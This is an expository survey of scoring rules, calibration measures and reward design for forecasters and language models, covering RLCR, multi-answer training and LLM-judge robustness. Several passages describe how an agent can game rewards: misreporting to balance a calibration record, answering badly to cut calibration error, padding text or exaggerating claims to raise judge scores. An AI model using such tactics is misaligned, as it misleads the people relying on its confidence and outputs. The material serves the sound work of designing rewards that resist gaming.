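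Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a result on a game in which an adversary picks each outcome while the forecaster picks a report. Each then sees what the other did and can adapt. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses its reports partly at random can keep its average calibration error close to zero in the long run, whatever the adversary does.

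The forecaster must randomize its reports to guarantee a low ECE. An adversary who could predict each report would make the event happen whenever the report was below one half and prevent it otherwise. Every report would then be off by at least one half, and the errors within each group would all have the same sign, so they would not cancel.

A later proof by Sergiu Hart explains why randomness is enough. If the adversary had to announce its strategy in advance, the forecaster could work out the probability of the next outcome and round it to one of $N$ evenly spaced values. Rounding contributes a total error of order $T/N$, and chance contributes at most order $\sqrt{NT}$ over the $N$ groups. Choosing $N$ near $T^{1/3}$ makes both of order $T^{2/3}$. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that some randomized strategy does equally well without the announcement.

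The average error thus falls slowly, like $T^{-1/3}$. This factor is 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. Qiao and Zhao (2025) report in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that later work slightly lowered the exponent for the total error from 2/3, and that no method can bring it below about 0.544.

Foster and Vohra's theorem means that a long, well-calibrated record doesn't prove that a forecaster understands anything. Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative, so they aren't necessarily as good as an expert's. Calibration still has some value to people who act on forecasts, because the modest guarantee that Kleinberg and colleagues proved for them holds even if the forecaster is ignorant.

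### Calibration measures that reward honesty

These failures led researchers to look for calibration measures that are truthful, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes expected error by reporting them. A measure that always equals zero is trivially truthful, so a useful measure must also be complete and sound. Soundness means that the error of miscalibrated forecasts doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

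Hartline and colleagues found a measure that exactly meets all three conditions when every forecast is made before any outcome is known. A cutoff chosen at random between 0 and 1 splits the reports into those below it and those at or above it. Within each part, the differences between report and outcome are added up and the total is squared. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by $T^2$, averaged over all cutoffs.

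To see why honesty is optimal, write $p_t$ for the true probabilities. For any split into parts, the expected error is

$$\frac1{T^2}\sum_{\text{parts}}\Bigl(\sum_{t\in\text{part}}(q_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\frac1{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t).$$

Honest reports make the first term zero. The second term comes from chance, and it is the same however the reports are grouped, because the variances of independent outcomes add. The usual squared version of the ECE divides each group's squared sum by its size. Every extra group then adds noise, so a forecaster gains by lumping its reports together.

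The guarantee assumes independent outcomes and no feedback. With feedback, the strategic forecaster in the block example would also have zero error on this measure, while the honest one would not.

Even without feedback, calibration error gives a forecaster little incentive to share what it knows. In the example with 1,000 events, honest reports have an expected error of 0.000241, while always reporting 0.5 has one of 0.000250. The difference is the honest forecaster's Brier advantage of 0.009 divided by 1,000. Always reporting 0.55 has an expected error of 0.00275, so the measure penalizes miscalibration much more than withheld information.

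A model that chooses the answer it rates could also lower its calibration error by answering badly. Chance contributes $p(1-p)$ for each answer, and the model could remove this term by again answering "a teapot" with a confidence of 0. Lu and colleagues identify the same kind of loophole in classifiers, where a false report can change which option counts as the model's answer. They fix this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of forecasts. An honest answer then contributes $p(1-p)+(1-p)=1-p^2$, which falls as the answer becomes more likely to be correct and is the counterpart of the $p^2$ that an honest model earns under RLCR.

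For forecasters who do get feedback, Haghtalab and colleagues propose tossing a coin for each round after the forecasts are in, and computing the smooth calibration error only on the rounds that come up heads. Their measure is the average of this error over all possible selections of rounds. A forecaster that doesn't know which rounds will count can't balance its record precisely. In the block example with 3,000 rounds, the honest and strategic forecasters both have an expected error of about 9 with this measure, instead of 13 and 0 respectively.

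Their theorem covers any sequence of outcomes, including dependent ones. The honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the lowest achievable error, and the constant doesn't grow with $T$. A forecaster may still reduce its expected error by misreporting, by up to that constant factor. The theorem also assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. If reporting 0 first would make all later events predictable, an agent would gain by doing so.

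A low error on this measure doesn't limit how much people can lose by acting on the forecasts. The U-calibration error of Kleinberg and colleagues does limit that loss, but it isn't truthful. Suppose 4,000 fair coin tosses are followed by 4,000 certain events. A strategic forecaster reports 5/8 for the tosses and for roughly the first 1,333 certain events, until the outcome has occurred in five eighths of those cases, and then reports 1. Its expected U-calibration error stays below a constant as the sequence length $T$ increases, whereas an honest forecaster's grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

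Qiao and Zhao prove that this conflict is partly unavoidable. No measure can be complete, protect every decision maker and be approximately truthful on all sequences, because a tiny change in a forecast can flip a decision at a threshold. Their alternative measure adds up the misses of all reports at or below each cutoff and takes the largest total. It also drops rounds at random, as before. This measure protects every decision maker, and it is truthful up to a constant factor if outcomes are independent.

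Dependent outcomes require the extra assumption that random noise of size $c$ blurs each true probability, so that the probability can't fall exactly on a threshold. The factor is then of order $\sqrt{\log(1/c)}$, with an additional error that grows only as a power of $\log(T/c)$. The assumption is reasonable if the forecaster's information is noisy.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sound and complete calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal with feedback, even for independent outcomes. Their simplest argument assumes that the measure ignores the order of the rounds. Suppose a forecaster predicts $n$ fair coin tosses followed by $n$ events that are certain to happen, and every toss lands tails. An honest forecaster has reported a 0.5 chance of heads $n$ times without a single head, so the record looks badly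 miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain events, exactly half of all the events given a 0.5 chance happen, and the record looks perfect. For large enough $n$, a sound and complete measure must assign the second record a lower error. A forecaster who is honest except in this one case therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

The case has a probability of only $2^{-n}$, so the gain may be negligible. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that comes extremely close to exact truthfulness:

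$$\max(\text{average smooth calibration error}-\tau,\;0)+\lambda\times\text{average Brier penalty}.$$

The allowance $\tau$ covers the calibration error that an honest forecaster would ordinarily incur by chance. Both $\tau$ and the weight $\lambda$ shrink as $T$ grows, and one permitted choice sets both to $T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.03 for a million forecasts. For large $T$, the honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable one by an almost exponentially small fraction. When the calibration error is below $\tau$, the calibration term is zero, so only the Brier term discourages a small misreport. Someone who needs a reward could just as well use the Brier score alone.

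### Calibration error as a diagnostic

If the agent's reward doesn't depend on the ECE, the agent has no reason to tailor its forecasts to lower it, so the ECE becomes informative again. A Brier reward of −0.24 may reflect poor forecasts or unpredictable events. The gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies within each group show whether people can take the forecasts at face value and, if not, in which direction to correct them. After training with GRPO, for instance, the ECE showed overconfidence that could not be seen from accuracy alone.

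Comparing models by their expected calibration error (ECE) is riskier. Lu and colleagues trained versions of one small image classifier on different portions of the data, applied a standard correction to each version's confidence, and tested them on photographs in 100 categories. When they increased the number of groups into which ECE sorts predictions from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed. Their truthful measures ranked the versions in the same general order with 5 groups as with 2,000. For models that are already nearly calibrated, a truthful measure consists almost entirely of the term due to chance, which is smaller for more informative forecasts.

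Picking the version with the lowest ECE also uses ECE as a reward rather than a diagnostic, since it favors models that give everything a similar probability. A developer can avoid this by using a proper score to choose the model and then checking that model's calibration.

Measured ECE also depends on the number of forecasts. In the example with 1,000 events and ten groups, a forecaster who knew every probability exactly would still have an average ECE of 0.025, so a measured value of 0.03 would be little evidence of miscalibration. For any set of forecasts, one can estimate the ECE to expect under perfect calibration by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and calculating the ECE each time.

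## Why are continuous and structured outcomes harder to score?

A yes-or-no event needs only one number, the probability that it happens. A waiting time, the output of fifty solar plants or a medical diagnosis can turn out in many ways, so someone has to choose what the agent reports. A single number omits most of what the agent believes, and for some kinds of number, no scoring rule makes the honest report the best one. A full distribution captures all of it, but a strictly proper score may penalize a serious error in the distribution so lightly that random variation in the scores hides the penalty.

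### What a single number can mean

Suppose the agent reports $r$ and the outcome is $y$. Three common rewards are

$$-(r-y)^2, \qquad -|r-y|, \qquad \begin{cases} -\alpha\,(y-r) & \text{if } y \ge r,\\ -(1-\alpha)(r-y) & \text{if } y < r.\end{cases}$$

If the reward is the negative squared error, its expected value is minus the variance of the outcome minus the squared distance between the report $r$ and the mean, so the best report is the mean. If the reward is the negative absolute error, raising the report slightly increases the reward when the outcome is higher and reduces it by the same amount when the outcome is lower. The best report is therefore the median, where the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower.

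The third reward weights the absolute error by direction, with a penalty of $\alpha$ per unit for a report that is too low and $1-\alpha$ per unit for one that is too high. The best report is the $\alpha$-quantile, the smallest value that the outcome is at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. If a patient the clinic hasn't planned for costs it nine times as much as an idle appointment, then $\alpha$ is 0.9. For the belief of 10, 20 or 22 patients with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best report is then 22.

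An agent that isn't told which of these numbers to report can look incompetent. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the prices were generated always forecast the true mean, while an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The table shows their average errors, with relative error calculated by dividing each miss by the forecast.

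| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist does so on relative error. The forecaster in the last row has the same knowledge as the one in the first, but reports the best number for each score, such as the median for absolute error. Whoever sets the reward should therefore either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the median, and use a score that fits it.

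### Numbers that no score can elicit

A quantity is elicitable if some score makes its true value the single best report. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, at least when the relevant averages are finite. *Coherence and elicitability* points out that value at risk, a standard measure of financial risk, is elicitable because it is essentially a quantile.

The variance is not elicitable. An outcome certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does an outcome certain to be 2. If a score elicited the variance, a report of 0 would therefore earn more than a report of 1 whether the outcome is 0 or 2. The report of 0 would then also earn more on average if a coin toss decided between the two outcomes. But the variance in that case is 1, so the report of 1 should earn more.

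A quantity is elicitable only if, whenever it has the same value for two distributions, it also has that value for every mixture of them. Gneiting credits this test to Kent Osband and uses it to show that expected shortfall isn't elicitable. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the largest 5% of losses.

An example shows why, with shortfall defined as the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. A loss that is always 1 has a shortfall of 1. A loss that is 2 with probability one quarter and otherwise 0 also has a shortfall of 1, because its worst half is equal parts twos and zeros. If a coin toss decides which of these losses applies, the worst half is one quarter twos and three quarters ones, so the shortfall rises to 1.25.

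The mode, or most likely value, passes this test because mixing two distributions with the same mode preserves it. When the list of possible outcomes is finite, a reward of 1 for an exact match elicits the mode. But an exact match with a continuous outcome has probability zero, and rewarding near matches only elicits the midpoint of the fixed-width interval most likely to contain the outcome. This midpoint approaches the mode as the interval narrows. Gneiting left open whether another score could elicit the mode, and in 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that none can in general.

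### Asking for a second number

The two certain outcomes have the same variance but different means. If the agent must report both the mean and the variance, no single report is best for both outcomes, so the contradiction disappears. One way to elicit the pair is to ask for the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$, each with a squared-error reward, and subtract the square of the first from the second. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* explains why this works in general: expectations are elicitable, and they remain so after a one-to-one transformation.

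A single formula can also reward both numbers directly. If the agent reports a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, let the reward be

$$-\log v - \frac{(y-m)^2}{v}.$$

Whatever variance $v$ the agent reports, the squared error makes the true mean the best choice for $m$. With that choice, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $v$ is $(\text{Var}(Y)-v)/v^2$, which is positive when $v$ is too low and negative when it is too high. So the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true variance, provided it isn't zero.

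Expected shortfall can be elicited in the same way, together with the quantile where the tail begins. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel established this in 2016. Suppose losses are positive and the agent reports the $\alpha$-quantile $q$ and the shortfall $e$ beyond it. A suitable reward is

$$-\log e - \frac{1}{e}\left(q + \frac{\max(y-q,\,0)}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The bracket is the tilted absolute error in another form, plus terms that don't depend on the report. Its average is lowest when $q$ is the true quantile, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall. The best $e$ then follows in the same way as the best $v$. In the example above, the certain loss has a median of 1 and the risky one has a median of 0, so the two cases again differ in the extra number.

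### Scoring a whole distribution

An agent that reports a whole distribution lets each reader work out the number they need. The logarithmic score carries over by using the probability density $f$, which is the probability per unit of the outcome, so the reward is $\log f(y)$. The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Written as a reward, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = -\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

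where $F(z)$ is the reported probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Each value of $z$ defines a yes-or-no event, and the integral adds up the Brier scores for all of them. Honest reporting is best for every one of these events, so it is best for the total.

The CRPS gives credit for probability placed close to the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome. Suppose one agent spreads its probability evenly between 21 and 22 degrees, another spreads it evenly between 30 and 31, and the temperature turns out to be 20. Both agents gave the outcome a density of zero, so both receive minus infinity under the logarithmic score. Under the CRPS, the first agent receives −1.33 and the second −10.33.

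They also differ in how fast the penalty grows as an outcome falls farther into the tail of a forecast. The table shows both for an agent that reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Outcome | CRPS | Logarithm of the density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.23 | −0.92 |
| 2 | −1.45 | −2.92 |
| 5 | −4.44 | −13.42 |
| 10 | −9.44 | −50.92 |

When an outcome is far from the center, the CRPS falls by about 1 for each extra unit of distance, while the logarithm of this density falls with the square of the distance. A single distant outcome can therefore dominate an agent's average logarithmic score.

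The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives an agent little reason to get small tail probabilities right. Suppose a river usually crests between 1 and 2 meters but has a 1% chance of cresting between 5 and 6. An agent that puts that chance at 0.01% loses 0.036 in expected logarithmic score, but only about 0.0004 in CRPS. It would lose as much CRPS by placing the usual range 2 centimeters too high. Under the logarithmic score, that shift would make the expected score minus infinity, because the forecast would give zero probability to crests in the lowest 2 centimeters of the true range.

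Rewarding the log density also lets an agent game the score if outcomes are rounded. When a weather station records whole degrees, an agent can concentrate its probability in spikes a thousandth of a degree wide at 19, 20, 21 and so on. This multiplies the density at the recorded value by about 1,000 and adds 6.9 to every reward, even though the agent knows no more about the weather. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded whole degree removes this gain.

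### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to check forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use such cases in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to introduce the statistical problem that always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy if people evaluate forecasts only after an extreme event.

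In one simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a signal and noise. The signal accounted for one third of the variance, and the outcomes had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect forecaster knew the signal and reported the correct distribution. A second forecaster ignored the signal. A third, the extremist, knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows their average CRPS over all cases and over the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, those above 1.64.

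| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.46 | −0.96 | −0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | −0.57 | −1.48 | −0.019 |
| Extremist | −2.05 | −0.79 | −0.575 |

The extremist comes last overall but first in the extreme cases. The logarithmic score gives the same reversal.

Even a perfect forecaster looks too cautious when we select cases with extreme outcomes, because those outcomes are usually partly due to luck. When the outcome in this simulation is 3, the perfect forecast averages only 1, while the extremist's averages 3.5. Selecting cases by forecast avoids this problem because outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias at a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted the demand. The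 bias is smaller when outcomes are highly predictable, because luck affects them less.

Scoring only some outcomes is a special case of multiplying the score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on what happened. If the agent's belief has density $g$, its expected reward is the one it would have, up to a constant, if its belief were

$$\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it best for the agent to report an altered belief. For example, if the weight is 1 for extreme outcomes above a threshold and 0 for the rest, the agent does best by reporting what it would believe if it already knew that the outcome would be above the threshold.

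To emphasize extremes safely, one can put the weight inside the integral:

$$-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

The weight now depends on the threshold $z$ and not on the outcome, so every case is included in the score. Each threshold still contributes a Brier score, and honest reporting still gives the best expected result. On an ordinary day, the extremist is penalized for all the probability it gave to values above 1.64. The last column of the table gives weight only to thresholds from 1.64 upward, and the extremist again ranks last.

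The logarithmic score has a similar version. If the outcome is above the threshold, the agent receives the logarithm of the density it gave that outcome. Otherwise, it receives the logarithm of the total probability it gave to values below the threshold. With either version, the agent can rearrange its probability below the threshold without changing its expected score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. A weight that is positive everywhere but larger for extreme values makes the rule strictly proper again.

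Weighting does not always make it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The perfect forecaster's lead over the one who ignored the signal shrank to 0.001 in the weighted column. Lerch and colleagues also compared a correct normal distribution with a distribution whose tails were too heavy. When they focused on the far tail, a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score identified the correct forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores. Statistical theory predicts this when one of the forecasts is exactly right, because the best test then uses the logarithmic score on all the data. The reason to use weights is that errors about extremes matter more to the reader.

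### Quantities that depend on each other

Suppose the operator of several solar plants must promise how much electricity they will deliver tomorrow. The operator needs to know how much each plant is likely to produce and whether the plants will have cloudy days together. If the output of each of two plants has a standard deviation of 1, their total output has a standard deviation of about 1.4 when the two vary independently and 2 when they are perfectly correlated.

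Averaging the CRPS over the plants ignores this completely, because each term uses the forecast for only one plant. An agent could report any dependence between them and earn the same reward. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, is strictly proper for the joint distribution. As a reward, it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-y\| + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reported distribution and the bars denote distance. With a single quantity, it equals the CRPS.

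Strictness guarantees that a wrong report lowers the expected score, but not that it lowers it by much. Take two normally distributed quantities, each with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5. An agent that reports them as independent lowers its expected energy score from about −0.872 to −0.879. Reporting one mean wrong by 0.19 would lower it by about the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, ignoring the correlation lowers the expected score roughly six times as much as that error in the mean. The energy score is less sensitive to the correlation because it depends on distances between points, and a moderate correlation barely changes the average distance.

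In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues measured how often such errors go unnoticed. They built 19 kinds of faulty forecast and adjusted the size of each fault so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. They then tried other proper scores, which forecasters often use because many models can produce samples but can't easily calculate the density that the logarithmic score needs. These included the variogram score, which uses differences between pairs of quantities, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which extends the earlier formula for a mean and a variance to several quantities and their correlations.

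The table shows how often each score detected the fault, averaged over problems with different numbers of quantities and using the most favorable number of samples. A score that cannot detect the fault would still raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Fault in the forecast | Average CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
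| All correlations missing | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| False correlations added | 8% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
| Correlations within pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One cluster of outcomes missing | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best on correlations, but the test data were normally distributed, which favored its formula. Like the others, it failed on the forecasts with a missing cluster.

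A test based on real solar data gave a more mixed result. Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to 9,864 linked quantities, treated it as the truth and introduced errors into its forecasts. Removing all correlations cut the plant manager's simulated profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, while the CRPS did no better than chance. Adding a small constant to every quantity cut profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this error, but the energy score detected it only 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. The logarithmic score detected every error, so these errors were easier to find than those in the table.

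Because the scores miss different errors, adding two together can help, and a sum of proper scores is still proper. Researchers can also score the quantity that matters for the decision, such as total production, alongside the production of individual plants. The total alone isn't enough, since errors at different plants may cancel out. Testing on more data also helps. One popular electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically test on only 7 of them, with 8,880 quantities to predict.

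Marcotte and colleagues studied how to evaluate forecasts, not how to train agents, but a learning agent faces much the same noise. If 30 outcomes are seldom enough to detect a wrong dependence, a training step based on a few outcomes gives the agent only a weak signal toward the right one.

### Several answers, each with a probability

A question to a language model may also have many possible answers, and a doctor may want three likely diagnoses instead of one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, from March 2026, extends RLCR to this case. The model writes $K$ different answers in one response and gives each a confidence $q_i$. With $c_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

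$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2.$$

Each correct answer adds a full point to the reward, but each confidence has a weight of only $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of answers. This is below 1, the weight at which deliberately failing can start to increase the reward, so a model should still give the answers most likely to be right. However, the smaller weight also weakens the incentive for accurate confidence. With three answers, correcting a confidence raises the reward by only a third as much as it would under RLCR. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must also sum to at most 1, but this doesn't restrict a model that reports its true beliefs, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't sum to more than 1.

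The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnoses, HotpotQA questions with one or both key passages removed, and short programming tasks. They compared it with a single-answer version of the same model, trained by ordinary RLCR and asked three separate times. In the table, the first answer is the first one listed or, for the single-answer model, one of its three answers chosen at random.

| Task and training | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | ECE of first answer | Tokens used |
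|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Diagnoses, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Programs, one answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Programs, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The model trained to give three answers found more correct ones on every task than the model trained to give one, and it used less than half the text. On diagnoses, though, its first answer was right much less often, so the single-answer model would be better for a patient who receives only one diagnosis.

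Calibration on HotpotQA worsened because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. A calibrated total would have been about 0.27, because the three answers included the right one only about 27% of the time. A model trained to give three answers without any confidence reward had nearly the same problem, with a calibration error for the whole set of 0.47, compared with 0.44 with the reward. Calibrated confidences would have earned more reward, but the model rarely produced them during training. The low weight on each confidence may have added to the problem.

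The programming results depend on what counts as a different answer. The researchers count two programs as distinct if their syntax trees, which describe the structure of the code, differ. They give an example of varied output in which two of the three programs use the same method, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store. A model can therefore collect points for trivial rewrites, but that wouldn't explain why its first program was correct more often.

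### Scoring free text

A review or a summary can't be marked right or wrong as a whole, so developers usually compare it with a reference text written by an expert. The simplest method is a language-model judge, but it may reward invented comments. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead turn the text into yes-or-no reports that a proper rule can score, and they apply this to students' reviews of each other's homework.

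A language model first lists the points that instructors raise about an assignment, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then checks whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. Silence counts as a report of how often the point usually holds. Suppose 20% of submissions have an error in the first step. One of the rules they discuss gives these rewards:

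| Student's review | There is an error | There is no error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an error | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says the step is correct | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the proof expects 0.5 from all three reviews, so padding a review with guesses doesn't raise the expected score. A student who has checked it earns 0.7 on average. The first result holds even if the language model misreads the student's text, because an uninformed student can't expect more than 0.5 from any reading of it. For informed students, honest reviews still earn the highest expected score as long as the model reverses their meaning less than half the time. Both results assume that the model reads the instructor's review correctly. The rule also ignores useful points that aren't on the list.

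Lu and colleagues then choose the proper rule of this kind whose scores come closest to the instructors' grades. On their peer-review data, this rule matched those grades better than the earlier proper rules did.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (August 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues tested whether common text scores can be gamed, using seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In one set of tests, they made texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence, and checked whether the average score fell. In the other, they changed texts without adding information and checked whether the average score rose. They used changes such as adding filler sentences, rephrasing the text and making every claim stronger, so that "a reasonable approach" became "a groundbreaking contribution".

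One study compared language-model judges with scores based on mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. Changing a text without seeing the reference can't increase the information the two share. The most successful of these scores splits the reference into single statements and uses a language model to check whether the text being scored supports each one. It then repeats the check with statements from the reference for an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first, so filler that would fit any task doesn't raise the score.

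The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings on two datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the number of failed tests.

| Score | Correlation, peer reviews | Correlation, summaries | Worse texts not penalized (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.63 | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.62 | 0.45 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.57 | 0.40 | 5 | 20 |
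| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.53 | 0.45 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information, word by word | 0.48 | 0.14 | 5 | 7 |
| Mutual information, whole text | 0.04 | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, by statement | 0.47 | 0.21 | 3 | 0 |

The judges' scores agreed best with people, but most of the manipulations raised them. Exaggerating the claims raised the scores from all four judges on all three peer-review datasets, and adding filler raised each judge's scores on at least one dataset. The design of the score matters more than the model used, since 20 manipulations raised the score when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and none did when it supplied the answers for the mutual-information score.

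Some of the judges' failures may not be mistakes. The rephrasing could reorganize a review, which may make it more useful. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new medical answers from the question alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. The new answers may have been better, though Xu and colleagues count this as a failure to notice lost information. Filler and exaggeration are clearer evidence of mistakes, because neither tells the reader anything new.

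The statement-based score isn't yet a proven training reward either. On summaries, its correlation with human ratings was less than half that of the best judge, so a model trained on it might neglect qualities that people care about. Its theoretical protection against manipulation also depends on how accurately it estimates mutual information. If the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, no manipulation can raise the expected score by more than $2\varepsilon$, but the error may be large for texts unlike the language model's training data. The tests used a fixed list of manipulations, whereas a model in training would keep searching for new ones.

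## Why are repeated predictions and multi-step outcomes harder to score?

An agent that makes many predictions in a row has no reason to misreport any of them if its reports affect only its own score. It may have a reason to misreport when other people learn from the reports, or when its reward depends on a running total.

### When the scores simply add up

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. For the day after, the chance is 0.8 if tomorrow is wet and 0.4 if it is dry. The forecaster reports one day at a time and receives a logarithmic score for each. If it rains on both days, the total is log 0.7 + log 0.8 = log 0.56, and 0.56 is the probability that the forecaster gave to two wet days. The same holds for a sequence of any length:

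$$\log q(y_1) + \log q(y_2 \mid y_1) + \dots + \log q(y_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}) = \log q(y_1,\dots,y_T).$$

Adding up the scores for each step is therefore the same as scoring a forecast of the whole sequence, and a forecaster does best by reporting its true beliefs at every step. In pretraining, a language model's score is this sum over the words of a text.

The sum of Brier scores isn't a Brier score for the whole sequence, but honesty is still optimal under it. Each honest report maximizes its own expected score, and earlier reports don't affect the scores available to later ones. A forecaster therefore can't gain by misreporting to make up for past bad luck, as it can when scored on calibration error. The same is true of AlphaBet's repeated forecasts of one event, since the early forecasts couldn't change the news articles that the model read later.

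### A market that pays for improvements

Suppose several people know something about tomorrow's rain, and we want to combine what they know into one forecast. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that the two obvious methods have opposite weaknesses. Paying each person a proper score produces several conflicting forecasts. An ordinary betting market produces a single price, but nobody will bet against someone they know is the only informed person.

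Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps one public forecast that anyone can change at any time. Someone who changes it from $r'$ to $r$ receives the difference between the two scores once the outcome $y$ is known:

$$S(r,y) - S(r',y).$$

For example, the public forecast starts at 0.5, Alice raises it to 0.7 and Bob raises it to 0.9. With logarithmic scores, they earn the following:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
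|---|---|---|
| Alice (0.5 to 0.7) | +0.34 | −0.51 |
| Bob (0.7 to 0.9) | +0.25 | −1.10 |
| Total paid by the sponsor | +0.59 | −1.61 |

The intermediate score cancels, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people take part. If the first forecast for a yes-or-no event is 0.5, the sponsor's total payment can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Alice can't change the forecast she replaces, so if she reports only once, she does best by reporting her true belief.

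### Why an expert might keep quiet

That argument fails if Alice can report again. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) gives an example in which an expert and the public want to know a number $x$. Each signal they receive is either $x+\varepsilon$ or $x-\varepsilon$, with equal probability. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$, so nobody can work out $x$ from one signal, but anyone who sees two different signals can average them to get $x$ exactly. The expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, the expert receives another on Tuesday, and everyone learns $x$ on Wednesday.

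If the expert reveals the first signal on Sunday, Monday's signal has a 50% chance of differing from it, in which case the public works out $x$ before the expert can. The expert gets to announce $x$ only if the first two signals match and the third differs, which happens 25% of the time. An expert who stays silent on Sunday still sees all three signals by Tuesday, while the public has seen only one. There is a 75% chance that the three signals are not all the same, so silence raises the chance of announcing $x$ from 25% to 75%.

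By staying silent, the expert also gives up the reward for Sunday's information. If that reward is $L$ and announcing $x$ exactly earns a further $K$, an honest expert earns $L + 0.25K$ on average and a silent one earns $0.75K$. Staying silent earns more when $K$ is more than twice $L$. Suppose $x$ has 500 equally likely values and one signal narrows them to 100. Under the logarithmic score, $L$ is log 5, or 1.61, and $K$ is log 100, or 4.61, so the honest expert earns 2.76 and the silent one earns 3.45. If $x$ can be any real number, $K$ has no limit and staying silent always earns more.

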